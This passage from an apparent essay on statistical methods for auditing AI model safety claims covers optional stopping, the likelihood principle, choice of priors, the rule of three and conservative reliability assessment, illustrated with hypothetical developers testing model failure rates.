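| 2.49% or lower | 100% |

An auditor might think that an unsafe model is equally likely to fail 3%, 4% or 5% of tests. For this auditor, an unsafe model has about a 23% chance of reaching 19, more than four times the chance the developer would quote. If the auditor starts at even odds and hears only that the developer reached 19, they should be about 81% sure the model is safe, not 95%.

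A model that fails 2% of tests, twice the claimed rate, always eventually reaches a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of 1% over 5%. This takes about 360 tests on average, compared with about 120 for a model that fails 1%. After about 1,700 tests, typically with 34 failures, the ratio reaches a million. Those results favour 1% over 5% by more than a million to one, but they also favour 2% over 1% by nearly 800 to one. A developer that compares only 1% with 5% never calculates the second ratio, although anyone can see the problem by dividing 34 by 1,700, which gives a failure rate of 2%.

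In the example with the harmfulness scores, Birch's prior covered every possible average, so a wrong verdict was nearly certain only very close to the boundary of the claim. When the test compares only two failure rates, 1% and 5%, a wrong verdict is certain for any true rate between 1% and 2.5%. The developer can also move this upper limit by choosing which rate to call unsafe. If it compares 1% with 10% instead, a model that fails nearly 4% of tests is certain to pass. The auditor can avoid this by testing the claim against all the rates above the claimed level.

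In a similar argument among psychologists, Rouder's *Optional stopping* (2014) simulated an experimenter who compares a small positive effect with a small negative one when there is no effect. The experimenter stops on reaching odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the positive effect, or after 80 observations. Odds of 10 to 1 came up twice as often for the positive effect as for the negative one, and Rouder noted that an experimenter with no limit on observations could always reach those odds for the positive effect. Rouder did not blame optional stopping for this. Posterior odds measure how plausible two hypotheses are relative to each other, and if both are badly wrong, the odds contain no useful information wherever the experimenter stops.

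This is correct, but it doesn't help an auditor when the developer chose the hypotheses. In *Reply to Rouder (2014)*, Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) accepted Rouder's account of what the odds mean. But they argued that if journals came to treat optional stopping as safe, researchers would look for the situations in which convincing odds are easiest to get, and other researchers would later refute many of their findings. A developer under pressure to release a model has a similar incentive.

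### When stated odds match the real ones

Rouder was mainly concerned with cases where one of the hypotheses is true. Erica Yu and colleagues had argued that nobody can interpret a Bayes factor if the researcher looked at the data to decide when to stop. (A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that, if a hypothesis covers many possible values, averages over them using a prior.) Rouder replied by simulating 20,000 experiments in which the true effect was zero and 20,000 in which it was 0.4 standard deviations, with ten observations in each, then calculated each experiment's posterior odds, starting from even prior odds.

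Rouder then picked out the experiments with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. If the odds are accurate, about 3.5 times as many of these should come from experiments with no effect as from those with one. The counts were 3,072 and 858, a ratio of 3.6. In a second round, each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. About 58% reached 10 to 1, and the stated odds still matched the real ones. They also matched when the alternative was a range of effects and Rouder drew each experiment's effect at random from the prior.

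The odds matched even when experiments stopped once the p-value fell below 5%, although that rule wrongly rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 11.5% of the experiments where it was true.

De Heide's short proof considers all the records on which a developer might stop with a likelihood ratio of exactly 19. Each record is 19 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, so the total probability of these records is also 19 times as high if the model is safe. The stopping rule affects which records are included, but not this ratio. This property is called posterior calibration, and the same argument works for any other ratio.

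### Priors chosen for convenience

The proof requires that the truth behaves as if it were drawn at random from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, pointed out that most priors used in practice don't meet this requirement. Researchers often use priors that few of them would bet on, such as default priors, which statisticians recommend for general use because they have good mathematical properties, or priors adjusted to make the calculation easier.

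Their main example is a test of whether a fertiliser changes the height of wheat, which averages one metre without it. The default prior for the size of the effect is a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it makes enormous effects fairly likely. For a type of corn that normally grows to two metres, this prior would give a probability of more than 1 in 20 that the new fertiliser raises the average height to eight metres or more.

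De Heide and Grünwald first repeated Rouder's check, drawing the effect at random from the Cauchy distribution, and found that the odds were calibrated with or without optional stopping. They then reran the simulation with the true average under the alternative fixed at 1.3 metres. With ten measurements in every experiment, the stated odds were slightly off. They were much further off when experiments could stop early at odds of 10 to 1, with a maximum of 25 measurements. In the experiments that did stop early, the stated odds were too high on average. Other fixed values gave similar results.

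The table of failure rates shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all models are unsafe and fail 5% of tests, and every developer tests until the likelihood ratio for 1% over 5% reaches 19. If the other half fail 1% of tests, all of them reach 19, as do about 5% of the unsafe models, so the real odds that a model reaching 19 comes from the better half are also about 19 to 1. But if the better half fail 3%, only 50% of them reach 19, and the real odds are a little under 10 to 1. If they fail 4%, the odds are about 3 to 1.

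De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, also simulated yes/no data, which are closer to pass/fail tests. They compared the voting preferences of 100 men and 100 women, much as an auditor might compare the failure rates of two versions of a model. Under one hypothesis, 50% of each group favoured the Democrats, and under the other, 45% of the men and 55% of the women did. A standard default method gave odds that roughly matched the real ones when the sample size was fixed, but not with optional stopping.

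These results depend on which true values count as reasonable. De Heide and Grünwald tried many in the wheat example, all fairly close to one metre, and they accept that the choice is debatable. They judged the size of the errors largely from plots. A Bayesian who really believes their prior can object that averaging over it is the right check. De Heide and Grünwald reply that even this Bayesian should want to know what happens if the prior is slightly wrong, and they quote de Finetti's warning that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable". An auditor has a simpler reason to care, since the prior in a developer's report is not the auditor's.

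### What the auditor should do with a developer's odds

How far an auditor can rely on a developer's Bayesian result depends on the kind of prior it uses. De Heide and Grünwald distinguish three kinds.

The priors that de Heide and Grünwald call type 0 cause no trouble. They apply to an unknown quantity that appears in both hypotheses but isn't being tested, such as how widely harmfulness scores scatter around their average. For some quantities of this kind, a special prior keeps the odds calibrated whatever the true value is, so the auditor and the developer don't need to agree about the scatter. This holds only under some stopping rules. De Heide shows that a developer may stop when the Bayes factor reaches a certain level, but not when the sum of the squared scores does. No type 0 prior exists for the quantity under test, and de Heide and Grünwald know of none for a pass/fail rate.

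A type I prior is any other default or convenient prior that stays the same however the developer designs the test, such as the Cauchy distribution in the wheat example. The odds are correct on average over the prior, but they can mislead for a particular true value, and optional stopping makes this worse. The auditor should repeat the calculation with several priors they find believable. If the verdict changes between priors, the developer's figure depends on its choice of prior as well as its test results.

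Type II priors depend on the design of the test, and sometimes on the stopping rule. For pass/fail data with a fixed number of tests, a common default is Jeffreys' prior, which weights each failure rate f in proportion to 1/√(f(1−f)). This prior makes a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as a rate between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use it whether they would take a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. Most refused, although the bet is favourable according to the prior.

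If the developer instead plans to test until the first failure, Jeffreys' rule gives a different prior, proportional to 1/(f√(1−f)), which favours low failure rates more strongly. Suppose an auditor receives a record of 149 passes followed by one failure, and the claim is that the failure rate is below 2%. The posterior probability of the claim is 89% if the developer had planned 150 tests, and 95% if it had planned to stop at the first failure. With an approval threshold of 95%, the record passes only under the second plan, even though both calculations are Bayesian.

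A developer that had no plan and stopped when it felt ready has no correct version of Jeffreys' prior. Nobody can check calibration either, because the prior from which to draw the true rate isn't known until the tests are over. The auditor can avoid this by asking for the counts of passes and failures and applying a prior chosen without looking at the developer's design.

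## Should the stopping rule change what the same results show?

An auditor interpreting a finished record can defend ignoring the stopping rule, as long as the statistical model allows for every failure rate that might be true. But the auditor has to consider it when deciding which testing procedures to accept, because two procedures can produce the same record and still differ greatly in how often they get a bad model approved.

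### One record, two p-values

Suppose Alder plans 100 tests of a new model and gets 2 failures, the second on the last test. Another developer, Cedar, decides to test until its second failure, because two failures would send the model back for retraining. Its second failure also comes on the 100th test. Both developers want to reject the hypothesis that their model fails 5% of tests.

Alder's p-value is the chance that a model with a 5% failure rate would fail at most twice in 100 tests. There are 4,950 ways to place two failures among 100 tests, so this is

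0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95^98 = 0.0059 + 0.0312 + 0.0812 = 0.118.

For Cedar, a better result would have been a longer wait. Its p-value is the chance that the second failure comes on the 100th test or later, which is the chance of at most one failure in the first 99:

0.95^99 + 99 × 0.05 × 0.95^98 = 0.0062 + 0.0325 = 0.039.

At the usual 5% level, Cedar can reject the hypothesis and Alder can't. The whole difference comes from records that neither developer got, with two failures in the first 99 tests and a pass on the 100th. Alder would count such a record as equal to its own, since both have two failures in 100 tests. Cedar would have stopped before the 100th test, so it would count the record as worse.

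The likelihood function is the probability of the results as a function of the unknown failure rate f. For Alder it is 4,950 × f² × (1−f)^98. For Cedar it is 99 × f² × (1−f)^98, because the last test had to be a failure and the other failure could be any of the first 99. Alder's function is 50 times Cedar's at every failure rate, so the 50 cancels out of every likelihood ratio. Both results favour a failure rate of 1% over 5% by a factor of 2.3, so an auditor who started with even odds between those two rates would now give 1% a probability of about 70%.

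### The two principles and Birnbaum's derivation

According to the likelihood principle, two results are the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihood functions for it are proportional. The stopping rule principle is narrower: the same data are the same evidence whatever non-informative stopping rule produced them. It follows from the likelihood principle, because the probability of a particular sequence of n tests with k failures is

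f^k × (1−f)^(n−k) × s,

where s is the chance that a developer who saw those results would have kept going until the last test and then stopped. If s doesn't depend on f, it cancels out of every likelihood ratio.

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, defend both principles on the condition that the statistical model is fully specified and any doubt about it is included among the unknowns. Gelman, in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, argues that if the quantity under test can change over time, a Bayesian can ignore a stopping rule that depends on the data only if the model allows for the change. A developer that adjusts its safeguards between runs may stop testing during a week with few failures, and an auditor who assumes a constant failure rate will take that week as typical.

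A Bayesian whose prior doesn't depend on the design of the test obeys both principles. Some default priors, such as Jeffreys' prior, do depend on the design. Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, quotes Berger conceding in 2006 that such priors lead to violations of both principles.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two ideas that many non-Bayesians accept, conditionality and sufficiency. Conditionality applies when, for example, a chemist tosses a coin to decide whether to send a sample to a laboratory in New York or one in California. If the coin picks New York, the accuracy of the Californian laboratory seems irrelevant to what the result shows. Sufficiency is the idea that two outcomes of the same experiment are the same evidence about an unknown quantity if they differ only in a detail that carries no information about it.

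To apply the derivation to the two developers, suppose an auditor tosses a fair coin and runs Alder's plan on heads and Cedar's on tails.

1. By conditionality, heads followed by 2 failures in 100 tests is the same evidence as Alder's result without any coin. Tails followed by a second failure on the 100th test is the same evidence as Cedar's result.
2. Suppose the auditor learns that one of these two outcomes happened, but not which. Alder's result is 50 times as probable as Cedar's at every failure rate, so the chance that the coin landed heads is 50/51 whatever the failure rate is. Learning how it landed would therefore reveal nothing about the failure rate, and by sufficiency the two outcomes are the same evidence.
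3. Alder's result and Cedar's result must then be the same evidence too.

The same derivation works for any two results with proportional likelihood functions. Anyone who gives Alder and Cedar different verdicts has to find a fault in it or reject one of its premises.

Mayo thinks the derivation is faulty. In a 2014 article, which she summarises in *“Intentions” is the new code word for “error probabilities”*, she argues that data can violate the likelihood principle without violating sufficiency or conditionality. If the auditor treats the two outcomes of the coin-toss experiment as one, the p-value is an average over both plans, about 7.8%. Under conditionality, the auditor should ignore the coin toss and report 11.8% for Alder and 3.9% for Cedar. Mayo holds that once the auditor knows which plan produced the data, only that plan's error rates matter, and the two plans have different error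 rates.

Birnbaum also turned against the likelihood principle. By 1968 he found it plausible only when the unknown quantity has two possible values, because in other cases it allows interpretations that are "seriously misleading with high probability". Safety tests are among those other cases, since a model's failure rate can take many values. The 1 in 19 limit on misleading evidence for a 1% failure rate over a 5% rate holds if the model fails 5% of tests, but not if it fails 2%. Birnbaum came to require that a method rarely produce strong evidence for a hypothesis when its rival is true, and produce it much more often when the hypothesis is true.

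### What the developer had in mind

The statistician George Barnard proposed the stopping rule principle in the 1940s because he didn't want an experimenter's intentions to affect the conclusions. In Savage's later summary, the design of a sequential experiment is what the experimenter intended to do, and that intention is "locked up inside his head". Savage said he had never been comfortable with Barnard's argument, but he used it with Edwards and Lindman in 1963. They also welcomed the freedom the principle gives experimenters to collect data until they have settled the question or "run out of time, money, or patience".

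Berger and Wolpert illustrate the argument with a scientist who brings a statistician 100 measurements to test whether an average is zero. The sample average is 2 standard errors from zero, which would be significant at the 5% level if the scientist had always meant to stop there. But the scientist admits that they would have taken another 100 measurements if the result had been disappointing. That plan gives two chances of success, so the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors and the scientist must collect the second batch. If the combined result is 2.1, it isn't significant, though it would have been if the scientist hadn't looked at the data after the first batch. If it is 2.2, the statistician asks about future plans again and learns that a third batch depends on a grant renewal, so they can't tell whether the result is significant until the funding decision is made.

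Mayo replies in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025) that error statisticians, who judge evidence by how often the method behind it goes wrong, don't reason this way. (QRPs are questionable research practices.) If a researcher planned 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.02, the p-value remains 0.02 even if the researcher admits they might have been tempted to continue after a worse result. The admission might be a reason to audit that researcher more strictly in future, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the finished trial.

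This protects Alder, which followed its plan. It helps less when a developer never had a plan, because the auditor would have to guess one to calculate a p-value.

Mayo also points out that an experimenter's intentions lie behind every part of a design, including the sample size, and nobody calls the sample size subjective. Livengood, in *Counting Experiments*, thinks the sample size is different because anyone can count the sample afterwards, even though the experimenter's intention helped to determine its size, whereas the stopping rule simply is the intention. Livengood imagines two pollsters who interview voters together without having discussed when to stop. One plans to interview 50 people, the other plans to stop at the 19th supporter of the liberal candidate, and the 50th person happens to be the 19th supporter. The same interviews give a p-value of 0.06 under the first plan and 0.04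 under the second.

Livengood suggests that a defender of stopping rules could say the pollsters ran two experiments at once. Experiments may be like statues, which exist partly because someone meant to make them, so a meteor that looks like a statue isn't one. Even if so, an auditor with a single set of interviews still has two p-values and no way to choose between them. Fletcher (2019), in *Stopping rules as experimental design*, recommends calculating the result under each plausible rule and reporting what the answers have in common. For 2 failures in 100 tests, the auditor could then report p-values of 3.9% and 11.8%, and higher ones if the developer might have checked for significance during testing.

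Fletcher also denies that intentions are hidden. Courts establish intent every day, psychologists measure it with questionnaires, and scientists routinely document their designs. But Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, worries about experimenters who lie about their plans. In one example, an experimenter plans 46 trials, gets 29 successes and finds a p-value of 0.052. The experimenter can report 0.036 without changing any data by claiming that the plan was to stop at the 17th failure. Alder could likewise claim to have followed Cedar's plan and report a p-value of 3.9% instead of 11.8%.

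Fletcher answers that attempts at replication will catch such people. The physicist Joseph Weber made public how he had collected and analysed the data behind his claim to have detected gravitational waves. Other groups couldn't reproduce the result, and by 1977 his work on gravitational waves had lost all credibility. This is less reassuring for an auditor, who may be unable to repeat a developer's tests. Repeating them also wouldn't reveal which plan the developer had followed, whereas a plan filed before testing would. Without a filed plan, the auditor can use likelihood ratios, since lying about the plan doesn't change them.

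Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, appeal to ordinary learning. A detective, a child learning to speak and a spam filter all weigh evidence without regard to why it stopped coming in. An auditor may feel more like a detective whose file was put together by the suspect's lawyer. The auditor should ask whether any results were left out, but that is a question about missing evidence. If the record is complete up to the point where testing stopped, the case for ignoring the reason for stopping is much stronger.

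### Procedures that are likely to mislead

The main case against the stopping rule principle, made by Mayo and the philosopher Michael Kruse, is that a result is weaker evidence if the procedure behind it was likely to mislead. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In Mayo's terms, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. She and Kruse object that ignoring stopping rules "can lead to a high probability of error" that the interpretation of the data doesn't reflect.

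Berger and Wolpert discuss a very small experiment that can mislead. The equivalent in safety testing is a developer who runs one test, stops if the model passes, and otherwise runs one more. If the model fails 5% of the time, the developer reports a failure rate of 0% in 95% of cases, 50% in 4.75% and 100% in 0.25%. The average reported rate is 2.6%, about half the true one. But if 10,000 developers do this, they will on average run 10,500 tests in total and see 525 failures, which is 5%. An auditor who divides total failures by total tests will therefore get close to the true rate, whereas averaging the reported rates would badly understate it.

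Fletcher's 2023 paper restates the objection without relying on p-values, so that Bayesians can't dismiss it as part of a framework they reject. Fletcher defines an experiment's confirmational reliability as the chance that it avoids confirming a hypothesis beyond a chosen degree when a particular rival is true. Its disconfirmational reliability is the chance that it does confirm the hypothesis beyond the chosen degree when the hypothesis is true. Fletcher then proposes two demands on any measure of confirmation:

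- **Adequate reliability.** Under the measure, every experiment in a given set must have at least some minimum level of both kinds of reliability.
- **Similar reliability.** If two experiments produce equivalent data and the measure counts them as equally confirming, their reliabilities must not differ by more than some set amount.

In Fletcher's example, a biologist catches fruit flies one at a time from a population in which either 50% or 60% have white eyes. The biologist stops as soon as the record favours 60%, even slightly, or after seven flies. If the true figure is 50%, half of these experiments end in misleading confirmation at the first fly, and others do so at the third, fifth or seventh. Overall, the experiment avoids misleading confirmation only 27% of the time, compared with 50% for a biologist who catches just one fly. If the first fly has white eyes, both biologists stop with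 the same record. By the stopping rule principle they have the same evidence, though their experiments differ in reliability by 23 percentage points.

These errors are frequent but tiny. A white-eyed fly multiplies the odds of 60% by 1.2 and a red-eyed one by 0.8, so the biologist always stops with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or less. That would raise a probability of 50% to 54.5% at most. Strong misleading evidence is much rarer. When only two failure rates are possible, the 1 in 19 limit means every procedure has a confirmational reliability of at least 94.7% at a likelihood ratio of 19.

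The condition of similar reliability is harder to satisfy. Alder planned 72 tests, while Birch stopped once its likelihood ratio for 1% over 5% reached 19. Both ended with 72 passes. The table shows how often each procedure would produce a ratio of at least 19.

| True failure rate | 72 planned tests | Testing until the ratio reaches 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 100% |
| 2% | 23% | 100% |
| 3% | 11% | 50% |
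| 4% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

The procedures differ by less than 3 percentage points at a failure rate of 5%, but by 77 points at 2%. An auditor who won't tolerate a gap that large must give Birch's 72 passes less weight than Alder's.

A Bayesian can reply that the auditor is comparing the wrong hypotheses, since 72 passes favour a failure rate of 1% over 2% by only 2.1 to 1. An auditor who allows for a rate of 2% will see that the record does little to rule it out, whether it came from Alder or Birch. This seems better than discounting Birch's record, because it also corrects the reading of Alder's. But it relies on the auditor thinking of the right failure rates. Fletcher's demands give some protection when the auditor hasn't, but Fletcher doesn't say how to set the minimum reliability or the largest acceptable difference, so the auditor wouldn't know how much to discount.

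If a coin decides between two experiments, the reliability of the whole procedure is the average of theirs, so Fletcher rejects conditionality. Mayo keeps it and rejects Birnbaum's derivation instead. For Fletcher, repeating the New York laboratory's test is not the same as repeating the coin toss and then running whichever test it selects. This position also has a drawback, because an auditor who adopted it might have to tell a developer that its results from an excellent set of tests count for less because a coin could have picked a poor one.

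Berger and Wolpert also argue from decision theory. Statisticians often want an estimate that is correct on average over many repetitions. For 2 failures in 100 tests, the standard estimate of this kind is 2/100, or 2%, under Alder's plan and 1/99, or about 1%, under Cedar's. Suppose a coin toss chooses the plan and the penalty for a wrong estimate is the square of the error. For this record, always reporting 1.5% then has a lower average penalty than reporting 2% under Alder's plan and 1% under Cedar's, whatever the true failure rate. Fletcher replies that this argument also assumes conditionality, so it won't persuade anyone who has already rejected that principle.

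### Reading a record and choosing a procedure

Sprenger and the philosopher Katie Steele take a position in between. In *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* (2013), Steele argues that results which could have happened but didn't are relevant to everyone, including Bayesians, when choosing a test, but only to classical statisticians once the result is in. Sprenger draws the same line between planning an experiment and interpreting it. On this view, an auditor can object to Birch's procedure in advance and still interpret its 72 passes exactly like Alder's.

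Steele thinks optional stopping seems suspicious partly because the choice of a stopping rule can reveal what the experimenter believes. If it does, the rule is informative and the stopping rule principle doesn't apply. Fletcher objects that this doesn't address the harder cases, since an honest researcher with nothing to reveal can also use an unreliable procedure.

Sprenger also argues that a classical statistician has no general reason to find out the stopping rule of a finished experiment. Suppose an auditor approves a model if the p-value for a 5% failure rate is below 0.05, and receives a record of 2 failures in 100 tests that doesn't mention a plan. The model fails the audit if the auditor assumes the number of tests was fixed at 100, but passes if the auditor investigates and learns that the developer followed Cedar's plan. Investigating leads to a better decision if the true rate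 is below 5% and a worse one if it isn't, so the auditor needs some prior opinion about the rate to judge whether investigating is worthwhile. In 2019 Fletcher answered that the problem comes from using a fixed significance level, and that people can care about stopping rules without using one.

When a developer proposes a procedure in advance, an auditor needs the table of failure rates. Alder's plan would reject more than half of the models that fail only 1% of tests. Birch's would approve all of these, all models that fail 2%, and half of those that fail 3%. If a 2% failure rate would do little harm, the auditor might prefer Birch's procedure. If that rate would be dangerous, the auditor should refuse Birch's procedure or insist on comparing failure rates of 1% and 2%. A Bayesian would weight the table's rows by their prior and an error statistician would look at the worst rows, but neither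 can choose a procedure sensibly without knowing the stopping rule.

Gelman blames many apparent problems with optional stopping on people who combine Bayesian inference with non-Bayesian decision rules, such as checking whether a 95% interval excludes zero. A reader replied that a fixed 95% threshold can be the best policy if a wrong approval does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. Gelman objected that such a scale makes no sense unless it corresponds to something like money or lives. If the safety claim is that a model fails fewer than 2% of tests, the reader's rule treats approving a model that fails 2.1% as exactly as bad as approving one that fails 50%. An auditor who weighs the actual harm at each failure rate will worry less about models slightly over the limit and more about models far over it.

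Planning a test and interpreting its results are harder to separate for an auditor than for a scientist with a single experiment. An auditor who approves every developer that shows a likelihood ratio of 19 has in effect accepted Birch's procedure for all of them, even if each decision seems only to interpret finished data. The auditor should consider stopping rules when writing the standard, by deciding which failure rates to compare and which testing plans to allow. After that, the auditor can interpret each record by its likelihood ratios.

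Some developers will still arrive with finished tests and no plan. The auditor can treat their results as evidence but refuse to approve a model based on them, much as a court can exclude evidence because of how the police obtained it, even if the court believes it is true.

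## How far do differing priors survive the same results?

Two parties who share a statistical model and a test record will come close to agreement if the tests go on long enough. When failures are rare, that may take more tests than anyone can realistically run. If the parties disagree about how a system's behaviour under test relates to its behaviour in use, they may never agree.

### What the two parties share

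In the example where the failure rate is either 1% or 5%, Birch starts at even odds and is 95% sure of the 1% rate after 72 straight passes. An auditor who started 10% sure of that rate would be 68% sure after the same results.

The auditor's odds were a ninth of Birch's before the tests, and no test result can change that ratio while both use the same model. Raising the odds ninefold takes about 53 passes, so the auditor always needs about 53 more passes than Birch to reach the same probability, and reaches 95% only at the 125th pass.

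The gap closes in percentage points. After 125 passes, Birch is 99.4% confident that the model is safe and the auditor is 95% confident, and after 200 both are above 99.7%. But the auditor still thinks the model is about nine times as likely to be unsafe as Birch does. If an unsafe model could do great harm, the difference between a 0.6% and a 5% chance of releasing one may determine whether release is acceptable.

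A developer that reports only a posterior leaves out the likelihood ratio, which the auditor could apply to its own prior. The posterior may depend more on the developer's prior than on its tests. Posteriors are also hard to combine. If Alder and an outside tester each run 72 different tests without a failure, and each reports a posterior of 95% from even odds, averaging the two gives 95% again. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 380, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 99.7% and the sceptical auditor's from 10% to 98%.

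A single likelihood ratio still compares only two failure rates. Seventy-two passes favour 1% over 5% by 19.5 to 1, but they favour 0.1% over 1% by only 1.9 to 1. With the whole likelihood function, the auditor can compare any two rates. If the tests are independent, the auditor can calculate that function from the numbers of passes and failures, so the developer needs to publish only those.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

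Suppose the claim is that the model's failure rate is below 1%, and the model passes 300 tests in a row. An auditor who started with a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%, now puts the probability that the claim is true at 1 − 0.99^301, or about 95%.

A second auditor has seen the same developer's earlier models fail about a tenth of similar tests, and starts from a Beta(5,45) prior. A Beta(a,b) prior weights each rate f in proportion to f^(a−1) × (1−f)^(b−1) and has an average of a/(a+b), here 10%. The first auditor's uniform prior is Beta(1,1). Each failure adds 1 to a and each pass adds 1 to b, so the 300 passes turn the two priors into Beta(5,345) and Beta(1,301) respectively. Under Beta(5,345), the claim has a probability of only 27%. The second auditor needs 864 clean tests to reach 95%, compared with 298 for the first.

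The evidence also moved the second auditor considerably. They gave the claim a probability of about 1 in 7,600 before the tests, and the record multiplied their odds by roughly 2,800, compared with about 1,900 for the first auditor. The auditors disagree on how strongly the record supports the claim because "below 1%" and "above 1%" each cover many rates, which they weight differently. They agree on how probable the record is at any particular rate, which is another reason to publish the counts.

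Priors matter so much here because a clean record sets an upper limit on the failure rate but provides little evidence about where below that limit the rate lies. Three hundred passes favour a rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1, so an auditor trying to distinguish those two rates will finish with nearly the opinion they started with.

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A model with failure rate f passes all n tests with probability (1−f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This probability falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So 300 clean tests give a limit of 1%, and 72 give a limit of about 4%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

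The 3/n rule comes from significance testing and concerns how often a worse model would do this well. Anyone who reads it as "the rate is 95% likely to be below 3/n" is assuming something very close to the uniform prior, and the auditor with the Beta(5,45) prior has no reason to accept that reading.

Even with the uniform prior, testing cannot practically establish very low failure rates. A claim of fewer than one failure in a million would need about three million tests without a failure. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

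### The worst prior that fits what the auditor believes

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on this problem for decades. Few assessors can defend a complete prior, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that an unrepresentative one can make an assessment overly pessimistic or dangerously optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable answer.

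Suppose the auditor will commit to a single statement, a 50% probability that the failure rate is 0.1% or lower, and the claim is still "below 1%". Clean tests favour low rates, so the least favourable prior puts the first 50% as high as the statement allows, at exactly 0.1%. It puts the other 50% just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean run counts against it least. After n passes, the odds in favour of the claim are then

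(0.5/0.5) × (0.999/0.99)^n.

After 300 passes this comes to 15 to 1, or 94%, and it takes 326 passes to reach 95%. Any other prior that fits the statement gives at least as high a figure. A developer and an auditor who both accept the statement can therefore use this figure even if they disagree about everything else. If the auditor would put only 10% on a rate of 0.1% or lower, the guaranteed minimum after 300 passes is just 63%, and reaching 95% takes 569 passes.

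The method works only if the auditor's stated belief is stronger than the claim being tested. If the auditor says only that the rate has a 50% chance of being below 1%, the worst prior puts half its weight just under 1% and half just over. The two rates are practically the same, so no number of clean tests changes the 50% probability that the rate is below 1%. The result is also conservative only about the parts of the prior the auditor didn't specify. The auditor with the Beta(5,45) prior gives almost no probability to rates below 0.1%, and couldn't honestly accept either statement.

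Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out worst cases for a more practical quantity, the probability that the software will run without failing in future. Suppose an auditor gives a 50% probability to the software never failing and doesn't specify how the other 50% is spread over possible failure rates. After 300 clean tests, the least favourable prior puts that other 50% on a failure rate of about 0.4%, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests and a much lower one would seldom cause a failure later. The chance that the next use fails is then at most about 1 in 1,100.

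After 3,000 clean tests, the worst place moves down to about 0.04%. A Bayesian can fairly object that nobody's prior moves like this, since a prior is what someone believed before seeing the results. The auditor should treat the answer as a limit on what people who accept the stated belief could conclude, not as anyone's opinion.

All these figures also assume that the tests are independent. If a developer makes 300 prompts by rewording 30 originals, and the variants of each original always pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run 30 tests. The rule of three then gives a limit of 10% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* includes such correlations in the conservative calculation, so doubt about independence weakens the claim an assessor can make.

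### Starting again after a failure

A developer whose model fails a test will usually fix the problem and test again, and the auditor has to decide how much the failure still counts. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, met this problem in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility had volunteered to show statistically that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when it had to shut the reactor down). With a uniform prior, showing this at 99% confidence takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure.

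If one demand did fail, the regulator would insist that the utility find and remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and set it the same test again. This disregards the failure and sets no limit on the number of attempts, so the software is certain to pass eventually, even if nobody fixes anything. The proposal seems strict because it also disregards the software's successes before the failure.

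The same trick works for a safety claim about an AI model. Say a developer needs 298 clean tests in a row to claim a failure rate below 1%, and restarts the count after every failure. If the model's true failure rate is 1.5%, the developer will still get its clean run, after about 6,000 tests on average.

Littlewood and Wright's first rule counts every failure. After each one, the assessor combines the whole history with the uniform prior and calculates how many more failure-free demands would bring the probability of the claim to 99%. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the system needs 5,635 more, compared with 6,634 if it fails on the first demand. For the AI claim of a failure rate below 1% at 95% probability, the rule requires 298 tests in total if there are no failures, 472 if there is one and 627 if there are two. A model that keeps failing too often may never pass, which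 Littlewood and Wright considered appropriate.

They were less happy with what happens after a late failure. If the software fails on the 4,602nd demand, just short of passing, it needs only 2,033 more, so its second test is easier than its first. Their second rule avoids this by having the assessor ask how likely the software is to get through its next 46 demands without failing, rather than whether its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The table shows the totals under each rule, both set at about 99%.

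| Failures so far | Demands needed for "rate below 1 in 1,000" | Demands needed for "next 46 will succeed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the second rule even the latest possible failure leads to a longer test than before, of 4,627 demands. The reason is clearest in Littlewood and Wright's version for software that runs continuously. After j failures in a total time t, the probability of getting through a further time t₀ without failing is

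(t/(t + t₀))^(j+1).

The fraction's exponent is 1 with no failures and 2 with one failure, so one failure means t must roughly double to keep the answer at 99%.

Littlewood and Wright preferred the second rule because it also accounts for the remaining 1% of doubt. Someone can be 99% sure that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 without knowing how high it would be otherwise. It might be 1 in 900 or 1 in 2, and that difference would matter to the software's users.

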